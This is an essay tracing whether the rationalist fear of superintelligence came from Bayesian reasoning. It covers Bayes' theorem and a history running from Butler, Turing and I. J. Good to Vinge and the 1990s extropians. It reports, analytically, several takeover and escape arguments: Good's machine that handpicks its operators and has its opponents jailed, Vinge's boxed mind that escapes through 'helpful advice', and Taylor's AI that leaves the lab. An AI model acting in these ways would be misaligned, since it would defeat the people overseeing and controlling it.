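# Where the rationalist community's concern about superintelligence came from: Bayesian reasoning, Eliezer Yudkowsky and older traditions

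## What is the dispute, and what would settle it?

Observers disagree about whether the rationalist community's method of reasoning produced its fear of superintelligence. The community is a loose group of people, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, who have gathered since about 2006 around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and a few later ones. Its name is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Members try to catch common errors of judgement and to hold their beliefs as probabilities, which they revise as evidence comes in. They call this Bayesian reasoning, after the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes. Many also believe that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task, could destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who started LessWrong in 2009, is the best-known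 advocate of both the method and this belief.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Datta, 2026), a review of the book of the same name by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes AI models that produce more intelligent models, which then produce even more intelligent ones. If the resulting machine is far more capable than we are and its goals differ from ours, we may not be able to stop it. This worry is no longer confined to the rationalists. Datta cites a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research led to the current generation of AI, signed it, as did Yudkowsky and Soares, who thought it was a severe understatement.

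### The exchange of 2 October 2025

Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter writing a book about the rationalist community's influence on the AI companies, asked three people with long histories in the community where its fear of superintelligence had come from. They were Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Zack Davis, a longtime member and frequent critic of the community's leaders. Vassar was president around 2010 of the Singularity Institute, according to Shapira's *Michael Vassar Says Rationalists Are DOOMING the World*. Yudkowsky co-founded that nonprofit in 2000, and it later became MIRI. The record of the conversation is an abridged transcript published by Davis, who wanted to change how Metz's book would tell the story.

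Metz brought up 2008, when Yudkowsky's essays on rational thinking were appearing on Overcoming Bias and Davis first met Vassar at a meetup of the blog's readers. But Metz said Davis's diary from the time shows that the guests that night were thinking about whether AI would kill them. He asked Taylor why that was "the natural outcome of this rational thinking". She said it was a good question and she didn't know the answer. Vassar interrupted to say that Metz had "inverted the cause and effect", because people were already thinking about AI. Taylor didn't endorse that explanation either, saying, "I don't want to assume a causal order here".

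She based this partly on a textbook she had read in high school, *AI: A Modern Approach*, which teaches Bayesian thinking and utility maximisation along with artificial intelligence. People who study AI have therefore usually met these ideas, and people who start with the ideas can apply them to AI and notice that it matters. She added that anyone who thinks for long about ideal reasoning may come to wonder what would happen if something else were much better at it. On her account, Bayesian reasoning and the fear of superintelligence developed in the same places and reinforced each other.

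When Vassar interrupted, he was denying that the fear came from rational thinking. Yet earlier in the same conversation he had told Metz that anyone who pursues truth even casually will conclude that AI destroys the world. The two remarks are consistent only because the first is about how the fear arose historically and the second is about where reasoning leads.

Metz's question is also imprecise. He asked about "rational thinking", which in this community covers the psychology of bias and decision theory as well as Bayesian reasoning. Evidence that one of these led someone to worry about AI is not evidence about the others.

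### The theorem, the philosophy and the badge

Bayes' theorem is a piece of arithmetic, "a mathematical triviality" in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). Its handiest form uses odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a claim's odds before one considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

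Suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a test comes back positive for 80% of the sick and 8% of the healthy. For someone picked at random, the prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 80 divided by 8, or 10, so a positive result turns odds of 1:99 into 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, 80 of the 100 sick and 792 of the 9,900 healthy test positive, so 80 of the 872 positives are sick. The evidence is fairly strong and raises the probability about ninefold, but the person still probably doesn't have the disease. If the prior were 1 in 10,000, the same result would raise it only to about 1 in 1,000.

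People dispute Bayesian epistemology, which is a philosophical view, but not the arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most of its adherents accept two norms. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and a person who learns something should drop every possibility it rules out and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 defended the first norm with an argument about betting. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim and 30% sure of its denial will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. That person pays $105 in total and gets back $100 either way, losing $5.

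These two norms put few limits on a person's starting beliefs, or prior. With some coherent priors, a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black, would expect the next one not to be black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians want further rules, such as the Principle of Indifference, which requires spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

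This matters a great deal for superintelligence because there are no past cases to count. In an email to Metz on 20 August 2025, Davis explained that rationalists apply probability to "things that have never happened before, like AI catastrophes", just as they apply it to the weather. That is a thesis of Bayesian epistemology and does not follow from Bayes' theorem alone. Even the full philosophy only justifies asking how probable the catastrophe is. Two people can follow every norm that most Bayesians share and still give wildly different answers.

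People also use "Bayesian" as a mark of identity. Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* begins with a reader whose friends "sound really enthusiastic" about the theorem and who looks it up and finds a single equation. The friends presumably also admire a style of thought in which people put numbers on their beliefs and change their minds without fuss. Someone can call himself a Bayesian for years without multiplying any odds, so the label is weak evidence that Bayesian reasoning led him to fear AI.

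### Five things that "came from" could mean

The claim that the concern came from Bayesian reasoning could mean any of these:

1. Bayesian reasoning came first in time, and the fear followed.
2. Bayesian reasoning is a premise of the argument for the fear, which fails without it.
3. Bayesian reasoning shaped the form of the argument, though the substance came from elsewhere.
4. Bayesian reasoning made other people receptive to a fear that Yudkowsky already had.
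5. Believers offered Bayesian reasoning afterwards, as a justification for what they had come to believe on other grounds.

Several of these explanations could be true together. None would show whether the fear is correct, since how people came to hold a belief doesn't determine whether it is true.

Only dated documents can settle which came first. For each person, we need the earliest post, essay or diary page that states the fear and the earliest that uses Bayesian ideas. Recollections from 2025 and magazine profiles are poor substitutes. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile essay in the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) reports that after leaving school Yudkowsky discovered transhumanism (the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits) in a book by Ed Regis. Watkins adds that he got the idea of the Singularity, a point at which superhuman intelligence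 makes the future unpredictable, from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Bayes has no part in that account, which favours Vassar. But Watkins also gets part of the disputed sequence wrong, placing the founding of LessWrong (2009) before that of the Singularity Institute (2000).

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence before he came to fear one, so three dates are needed in his case: when he became interested in superintelligence, when he took up Bayesian ideas and when he became afraid. His readers may have followed a different order, and some may well have encountered Bayesian ideas in his essays before they had thought about AI.

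One can test whether Bayesian reasoning is a premise of the argument for concern about superintelligence by writing the argument out, removing everything Bayesian and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Biography cannot answer this, because it is a question about the argument. In a short version of one step, Taylor told Metz that an AI with almost any goal would want to escape from its makers' laboratory, since even a perfectly moral one could do more good outside. Whether or not she is right, this step does not depend on any view about how to revise beliefs. Vassar thinks the whole conclusion would be obvious to a ten-year-old, and cites *Frankenstein*.

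It also helps to find people who share the fear but did not get it from the rationalists. Davis brought up Hinton as an example in an earlier interview with Metz on 12 August 2025, published under the name ZMD as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Hinton's own impression is that the existential threat is above 50%, and he clearly did not get that from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. That is true but misses the point, because Hinton could be wrong and still have reached his view without the rationalists' help.

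One part of the case does rely on probability theory. Metz asked why it would be rational to spend a life on preventing this catastrophe if its probability were low. The textbook reply is an expected-utility argument, which weighs each outcome's value by its probability, so that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. That argument requires a probability for an unprecedented event. Davis and Vassar instead denied that the probability was low. Taylor then pointed out that even a high probability might not justify the effort if nothing anyone did would help.

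The best evidence on form is an argument that Metz, Taylor, Davis and Vassar had about a brick. Metz said there was a definite probability that a brick would fall on his head as he left his house, and he asked for the probability that AI would kill him that day. Taylor made a rough estimate by assuming that superintelligence was equally likely to arrive on any day in the next hundred years. The chance of it arriving that day would then be about 1 in 36,500, and Taylor multiplied this by the chance that it would kill Metz once it existed. Metz objected that bricks exist and this AI is hypothetical. Davis and Vassar replied that the particular brick, falling at the particular moment, is hypothetical too, and Vassar called this "the literal whole point of Bayesianism".

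They seem to be right on the narrow point that a Bayesian can put both events on one scale. But the number came almost entirely from Taylor's assumptions. She assumed that superintelligence would arrive within the century and was equally likely to arrive on any day, much as the Principle of Indifference would suggest, though she admitted that this was "not exactly right". She said only that the chance it would then kill him was "arguably high". Nobody in the room updated on any evidence. The reasoning was Bayesian in form, but its alarming content was assumed. To find out whether this holds more widely, one could compare warnings about runaway machines from before the rationalists with those from after. If the steps are the same and only the later authors attach probabilities, then Bayesian reasoning mostly changed the form of the warnings.

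The claim about receptive readers is the one Davis himself defends. In his August email he asked why Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence rather than that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose visions of the Singularity were far easier to dismiss as a technological religion. He answered that Yudkowsky's philosophy of rationality seemed credible to people in Silicon Valley who were already fluent in science, while immortality and nanotechnology on their own did not.

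The theory is plausible, but testing it requires evidence of what readers thought about AI before and after they took up Bayesian ideas, and what similar people thought who never did. Without that comparison, selection could fully explain their concern. Metz asked whether the people who gathered around the essays worried about AI because they were already following Yudkowsky, and Davis said, "I think so." Taylor agreed. The 2008 meetup illustrates the difficulty. It followed a Singularity Summit in San Jose, which Davis had skipped, and people in town for the conference would have talked about AI with or without Bayes. Trust is another possible explanation, since a reader who admires Yudkowsky on human error may simply believe him about machines. Vassar maintained that people defer to Yudkowsky because he made arguments they could check, to which Davis answered, "Well, not these days."

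The remaining suspicion is that the probabilities were added later to justify an older belief. Programmable Mutter's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, presents "AI" and "transhumanism" as new names for the ambitions of the alchemists. Even if that history is right, a late justification can be a good one. Someone may pick up a belief from a novel at fifteen and find a sound argument for it at thirty, so the test is whether the belief responds to evidence.

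Yudkowsky's essays contain a test for this, which Davis retold to Metz. A journalist has to prepare explanations for both a rise and a fall in bond prices. She can make a story fit either result afterwards, so only her prediction of which story she will need shows what she really believes. By the same standard, people who fear superintelligence should have written down in advance what would lower their estimate of the danger, and lowered it when that happened. Taylor remembered one case that comes close. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass through the human range, from village idiot to Einstein, almost at once. He conceded that he had been wrong when someone pointed out that AI had hovered around the human level for some time, but Taylor did not say whether he had become any less afraid.

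## Who first argued that machines could run away from human control?

In 1863, about eighty years before the first electronic computers, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines* that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and he recommended destroying every one of them. Butler is the earliest entry in a timeline that Muehlhauser (2012) compiled for LessWrong in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which includes novels and a play as well as technical papers. Because Muehlhauser was looking for forerunners of ideas that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed, the timeline shows that the ideas are old, but not how many people took them seriously.

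Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, gave the same warning in a lecture in 1951. He said that once machines could think, they probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another passage from that year, in which Turing considered keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but thought that even then we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not explain why machines would want control or what they would do with it.

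Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a more specific worry in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*. A machine may act so fast that it has finished before we notice anything wrong. He argued that if we can't interfere once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. A machine with the wrong definition of victory might sacrifice the country's survival to win a war on points. Wiener also doubted that a slave could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, but the danger he described could come from a fast machine with the wrong goal even if it was no cleverer than people.

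### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician, explained how machine intelligence might run away. He had been the main statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Writers usually date his argument to 1965, but he had already made it in a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought the result might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

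Good may have had the idea even earlier. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he cites for it a page of a statistical journal from 1951, the year of Turing's lecture. The two men had talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, according to the filmmaker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

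In the 1962 chapter, Good described how the process might start. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had a human form for only about the last million, so he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with a human baby's potential, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

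The famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had finished a first draft by April 1963, according to a note from the paper that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. The argument takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
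2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

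Steps 1 to 3 are close to a proof. People designed the first such machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on it, unless no improvement is possible. Step 4 needs an extra assumption about how quickly improvements become harder to find. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, then after a hundred generations the machines are almost 14,000 times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. We can't tell from Good's definition which of these is more realistic, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

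He had seen part of this problem in 1962, when he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there was a ceiling, he wrote, the main hope for an explosive development in science would be "specially bred men and women". He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

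The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had raised an economic objection, that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intelligence could be built, an ultraintelligent one could probably be built for double the cost. His reply matters because his definition doesn't show that anyone would ever build the machine in step 1.

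As Barrat complains, people who quote the paragraph often leave out the condition in step 5. One web page of quotations, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, omits it. The condition is strange because Good expected the machine itself to tell us how to control it. The machine would have to be docile before we knew how to keep it docile, and we would have to trust its answer. Muehlhauser quotes a similar suggestion from 1982, when Good wondered whether to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical one.

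### Weight of evidence

Good was also one of the leading Bayesian statisticians of the twentieth century. You On AI's *I. J. Good* credits him with developing the "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' theorem into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park measured this weight in decibans. The weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 gives 10 decibans, a ratio of 100 gives 20 and a ratio of 2 gives about 3. Evidence against a claim has a negative weight.

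In the earlier disease example, the prior odds of 1:99 are about −20 decibans, and a positive result adds 10, which gives −10. A second positive result adds another 10 if the two tests' errors are independent, bringing the total to about 0, or even odds. Adding scores was convenient for codebreakers, who could score many small clues about the settings of a German cipher machine, total the scores and drop the settings that had become very improbable.

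A claim with a probability of zero is at minus infinity on this scale, and no finite amount of evidence can raise it. Good's friend and fellow statistician Golde Holtzman told Barrat that this was why Good had raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1.

### Where Good used probability

Good knew Bayesian methods thoroughly, but his explosion argument doesn't use them. Its five steps contain no prior, no likelihood ratio and no observation to update on. A reader who didn't know Bayesian reasoning, or who rejected it, could therefore still accept the argument.

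Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he called his claim about doubling the cost only "fairly probable". Bayesians talk this way about things that have never happened, but so do most forecasters. The century ended without such a machine, and his guess of 1978 had already proved wrong.

Good also used probability in thinking about how an intelligent machine would work. In 1959 he published "Could a machine make probability judgments?", and his notes from 1962 discuss how a machine might reinforce its own successful classifications. Most of the 1965 paper is about a theory of the brain, based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of groups of neurons that work together. Good discusses "probabilistic regeneration" in his account of communication and meaning, as organism.earth records. This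 suggests that a Bayesian statistician would be interested in AI because a theory of how to learn from evidence is also a partial design for a machine that learns.

Good made his most Bayesian argument for concern in 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, where he proposed an association for dealing with the dangers. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Good reasoned that even if the chance of having an ultraintelligent machine soon was small, "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad," that it was not too early to consider the possibility. This is in effect an expected-utility argument, made decades before LessWrong existed. But Good was arguing for preparation, and he assumed that the machine could have enormous effects.

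In 1970 Good also explained why Turing's idea of turning off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He was reasoning about what a clever adversary would do, which didn't require probabilities.

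### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He reportedly took this back in 1998, in a biography the IEEE Computer Society requested when it gave him an award. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good writes in the third person that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" because international competition means we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and that he "thinks we are lemmings."

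The evidence for this is thin. Barrat says that nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony and that probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, knew it existed. She gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. The story depends on one document and one writer, who gets some dates wrong. Barrat puts Good's birth in 1915, while the IEEE Computer Society gives 9 December 1916. He also says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network, in 1960, and that Good came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion afterward, but Good's report on perceptrons is from June 1959 and already contains the idea. A second copy of the biography would help, as would comparing Barrat's text with the published excerpts from Good's acceptance speech that the Chess Programming Wiki cites.

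Still, the quotation is probably genuine. Before she found the document, Pendleton told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, although Barrat is our only source for that too. The text also repeats Good's 1965 remark that man will probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image", which sounds like an author quoting himself.

Barrat calls it a U-turn and says he had always grouped Good with the optimists, but Good had written about extermination in 1959. His view of international politics seems to have changed most. In 1962 he expected that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would hold a summit and decide to connect themselves into one, and he wanted the United Nations to control it. By 1998 he apparently thought rivalry between countries would prevent anyone from stopping. The passage gives no probability for extinction and no new evidence about machines.

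### Solomonoff's infinity point

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff was another probability theorist who thought early about runaway machines. In the 1960s he developed a general theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. In "The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence" (1985) he considered what would happen once machines could do the work of the whole community of computer scientists.

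Suppose people spend the same amount every year on machines that do computer research. The machines make computers cheaper, so the next year's money buys more of these machines, which make computers even cheaper and faster. If the first doubling of capacity takes four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into eight years. Solomonoff called the date when his equations reach infinity the "infinity point". No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equations must stop working before then, but the machines might already be far more capable than us.

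Solomonoff's argument supplies the assumption about the speed of improvement that Good left out. He derived his result from rates of growth, without using Bayes' theorem, and it fails if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough.

Good and Solomonoff are weak evidence that studying probability leads people to think about superintelligence. They are two cases chosen because they fit, and plenty of probability theorists never wrote about the subject. Both men were also present at the beginnings of computing or AI, which would explain their interest at least as well. Good worked with some of the first electronic computers, and Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

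### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, turned Good's intelligence explosion into a prediction about the end of the human era. In *The Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote that within thirty years we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He described four routes to it. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

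The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had been improving steadily for decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still about four years away.

Vinge quotes Good's 1965 paragraph, including its condition that the machine be docile. He credits Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but says that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. His criticism is fair to the passage he quotes, but not to what Good wrote in 1959 and 1970.

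Vinge also rejected a proposal by Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, to confine such machines and examine their results safely. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one of their days gives the prisoner about 2,700 years to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. If he is right, Good's plan of asking the machine how to control it is dangerous, because its answer might help it escape.

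The example involves only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He thought competition would also keep governments from stopping the process, because a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Good reportedly gave much the same reason five years later.

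These arguments differ in strength. The locked-house argument shows that a very fast mind would have time to plan, but not that a good plan exists, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. The competition argument holds only if rivals cannot agree to hold back and safe machines are much less useful.

Vinge called human extinction "one possibility" but did not estimate its probability. He reasoned from trends, competition and the way humans treat animals. Readers took up his essay on the mailing list of the extropians, an optimistic branch of transhumanism, but he was less single-minded than they might suggest. He had hoped that improving human minds would be a safer route to superintelligence, but ended up unsure. He wrote that humans carry millions of years of deadly competition with them, so a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder.

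He also described what we should see if he was wrong. Some researchers believed that a single neuron does far more computing than most people assume, which could leave the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If they were right, or if the philosophical critics of machine intelligence were, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. He did not mention Bayes, but Yudkowsky later asked people who claim to believe something to make this kind of commitment in advance.

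## What did the transhumanists of the 1990s pass on?

Vinge's keenest readers in the 1990s included the extropians, who gathered around the magazine Extropy and its mailing list. Their leader, the British philosopher Max More, founded the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s and organised its five Extro conferences, "the first explicitly transhumanist conferences" according to *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More* (2010). The movement's name plays on entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More defined extropy as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and an extropian as someone who seeks to increase it.

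The mailing list's archive is a better source for what extropians believed than later recollections, because its posts are dated. Three people who matter later in this history wrote about the Singularity there in September 1998: the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Yudkowsky would go on to publish on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, which began eight years after these posts. In a post selected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson explained that he hadn't answered Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploads because he wanted people to discuss Vinge's ideas, and he supposed that he should stop answering Yudkowsky too.

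### Assemblers, uploads and robot children

Much of what extropians expected came from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Drexler proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), a hostile article that calls his followers a cult, describes an assembler as no more than a few hundred atoms across, with gears whose teeth are single atoms. Such machines might make almost anything cheaply and repair a body cell by cell. Many extropians hoped the machines would one day revive people whose bodies or brains had been frozen at death, and More founded an English cryonics organisation. Few extropians could check the engineering. Yudkowsky told the list that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and took Drexler's word for its speed.

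Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted the growth of computing power and estimated how much a human brain has. He expected machines to become our intellectual equals when the curve reached that estimate, which would happen by 2040 according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He also described how a person might move into a computer, which extropians called uploading. A robot surgeon would peel away the brain of a conscious patient layer by layer and simulate the neurons in each slice, until the whole mind was running as software.

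Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, described intelligent machines as the next stage of evolution. Over at least three billion years, blind chance had collected about a billion useful bits of information in our DNA. It had then produced nervous systems that could learn, which was faster. Culture was faster still, and intelligent machines would carry it on without us. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec, a respected roboticist, predicted this long before Yudkowsky did, but he saw it as good news and said that what awaited us was "not oblivion".

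Drexler was more worried. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, quotes his warning that artificial bacteria made by nanotechnology could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem. If replicators copied themselves once an hour, one would become about 17 million after a day and about 280 trillion after two, as long as the raw materials lasted. The replicators wouldn't need intelligence or ill will, and one accident might be enough to start the process.

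Drexler gave the dangers a chapter, "Engines of Destruction". His answer to them, as Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986* summarises it, was that competition drives technology forward and we can't slow it down, so we must get better at foresight. Vinge said much the same about AI in 1993. Drexler's readers therefore knew of a technology that might kill everyone by accident, with no chance to learn from the mistake, and that nobody could simply forbid. His warning doesn't depend on Bayesian reasoning. Later arguments made similar claims about superintelligence. The resemblance doesn't prove that they came from Drexler, but his readers would have found them familiar.

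### Optimism as a virtue

Extropians were unlikely to be receptive to fears about superintelligence. In a 1992 essay, More called "dynamic optimism" a virtue, and in his list post *Re: RELIGION: The meaning of Life* (1997) he defended it against the charge that it was a kind of faith, saying it was reason applied to improving things. When Chislenko, another list member, announced a debate about the Singularity in November 1998, he called the subject "a black hole in the Extropian worldview", meaning that no one could see much beyond it.

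The mood is clearest in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998). Yudkowsky recalled in this post that he had been sure superintelligent beings would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. He still thought they would be ethical, but now accepted that they might take us apart for spare atoms because it was efficient. He asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater".

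Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of such outcomes were 0% or 90%. Someone who cared about humanity's survival above all else could not have written that. If extinction is acceptable for the sake of something greater, a high probability of extinction changes little in an expected-utility calculation. Better probability theory alone would not have made the Yudkowsky of 1998 afraid. He would also have had to change his mind about what was valuable, or about what the machines would do with the world after humans were gone.

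### The debate on Vinge's Singularity

The best record of how extropians argued about superintelligence is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection that Hanson edited in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Good, Drexler, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each comment, and a two-week discussion followed on the extropian list.

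More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he saw no reason for them to quickly surpass it. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists hadn't made anyone much smarter. Even a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

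Hanson objected that each further improvement takes more effort, because people make the easiest ones first. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but the rise hadn't accelerated. Engineers had better computers but weren't improving chips any faster, because chips had also become harder to design.

Hanson also criticized a calculation of Yudkowsky's, which was a version of Solomonoff's infinity point with computers doing the research and a first doubling that took two years instead of four. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change in how fast computers improved, and that if the number of computer researchers doubled next year, we wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. Hanson seems to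 have had the stronger argument, although his evidence was all about human researchers, who can't rewrite their own brains.

Yudkowsky's comment was the most extreme of the thirteen. He thought the Singularity was certain and good, and that the final step might take a fraction of a second. He would side with the superintelligences over humanity if it came to a choice. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this, which made him suspicious of himself. He observed that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both wonderful and inevitable.

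*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight comments, including Bostrom's. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier purpose than the one it had. He thought this was at most a fact about human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. Its only goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. This is an early version of what he later called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But in 1998 he didn't sound alarmed. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine, and thought a superintelligence would get unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake.

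Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, came closest to a Bayesian argument. Vinge had said that the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. Nielsen answered that we can predict an event to some degree whenever we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others, as with the 1996 American presidential election, which Clinton was very likely but not certain to win. Davis explained the same thesis to Metz in 2025, that one can put probabilities on things that have never happened. The argument did not make Nielsen fearful, because he thought it "highly questionable" that AI would come to dominate every area of life that humans care about.

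Danger came up mostly in Vinge's replies. He said that his version of the Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and that a slow transition would be much safer than the sudden one he expected. He most feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race, in which two countries each believe that the first to build a superintelligence will win permanently, and take bigger and bigger risks as their spies report on each other's progress. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted that anyone could get so far ahead, because the United States had built nuclear weapons first and still couldn't control their development everywhere else.

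Yudkowsky posted his own theory of why people disagreed as a parody of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity revealed itself to Vinge, a mathematician, as the point where models break down; to Hanson, an economist, as one more economic revolution; and to Yudkowsky, who loved intelligence, as the triumph of intelligence. Although he was joking, the participants' professions do predict their positions fairly well, and much better than their theories of rationality would. Hanson's other posts show that he knew more about Bayesian inference than most people on the list, yet he was one of the sceptics.

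### A creed of rationality without Bayes

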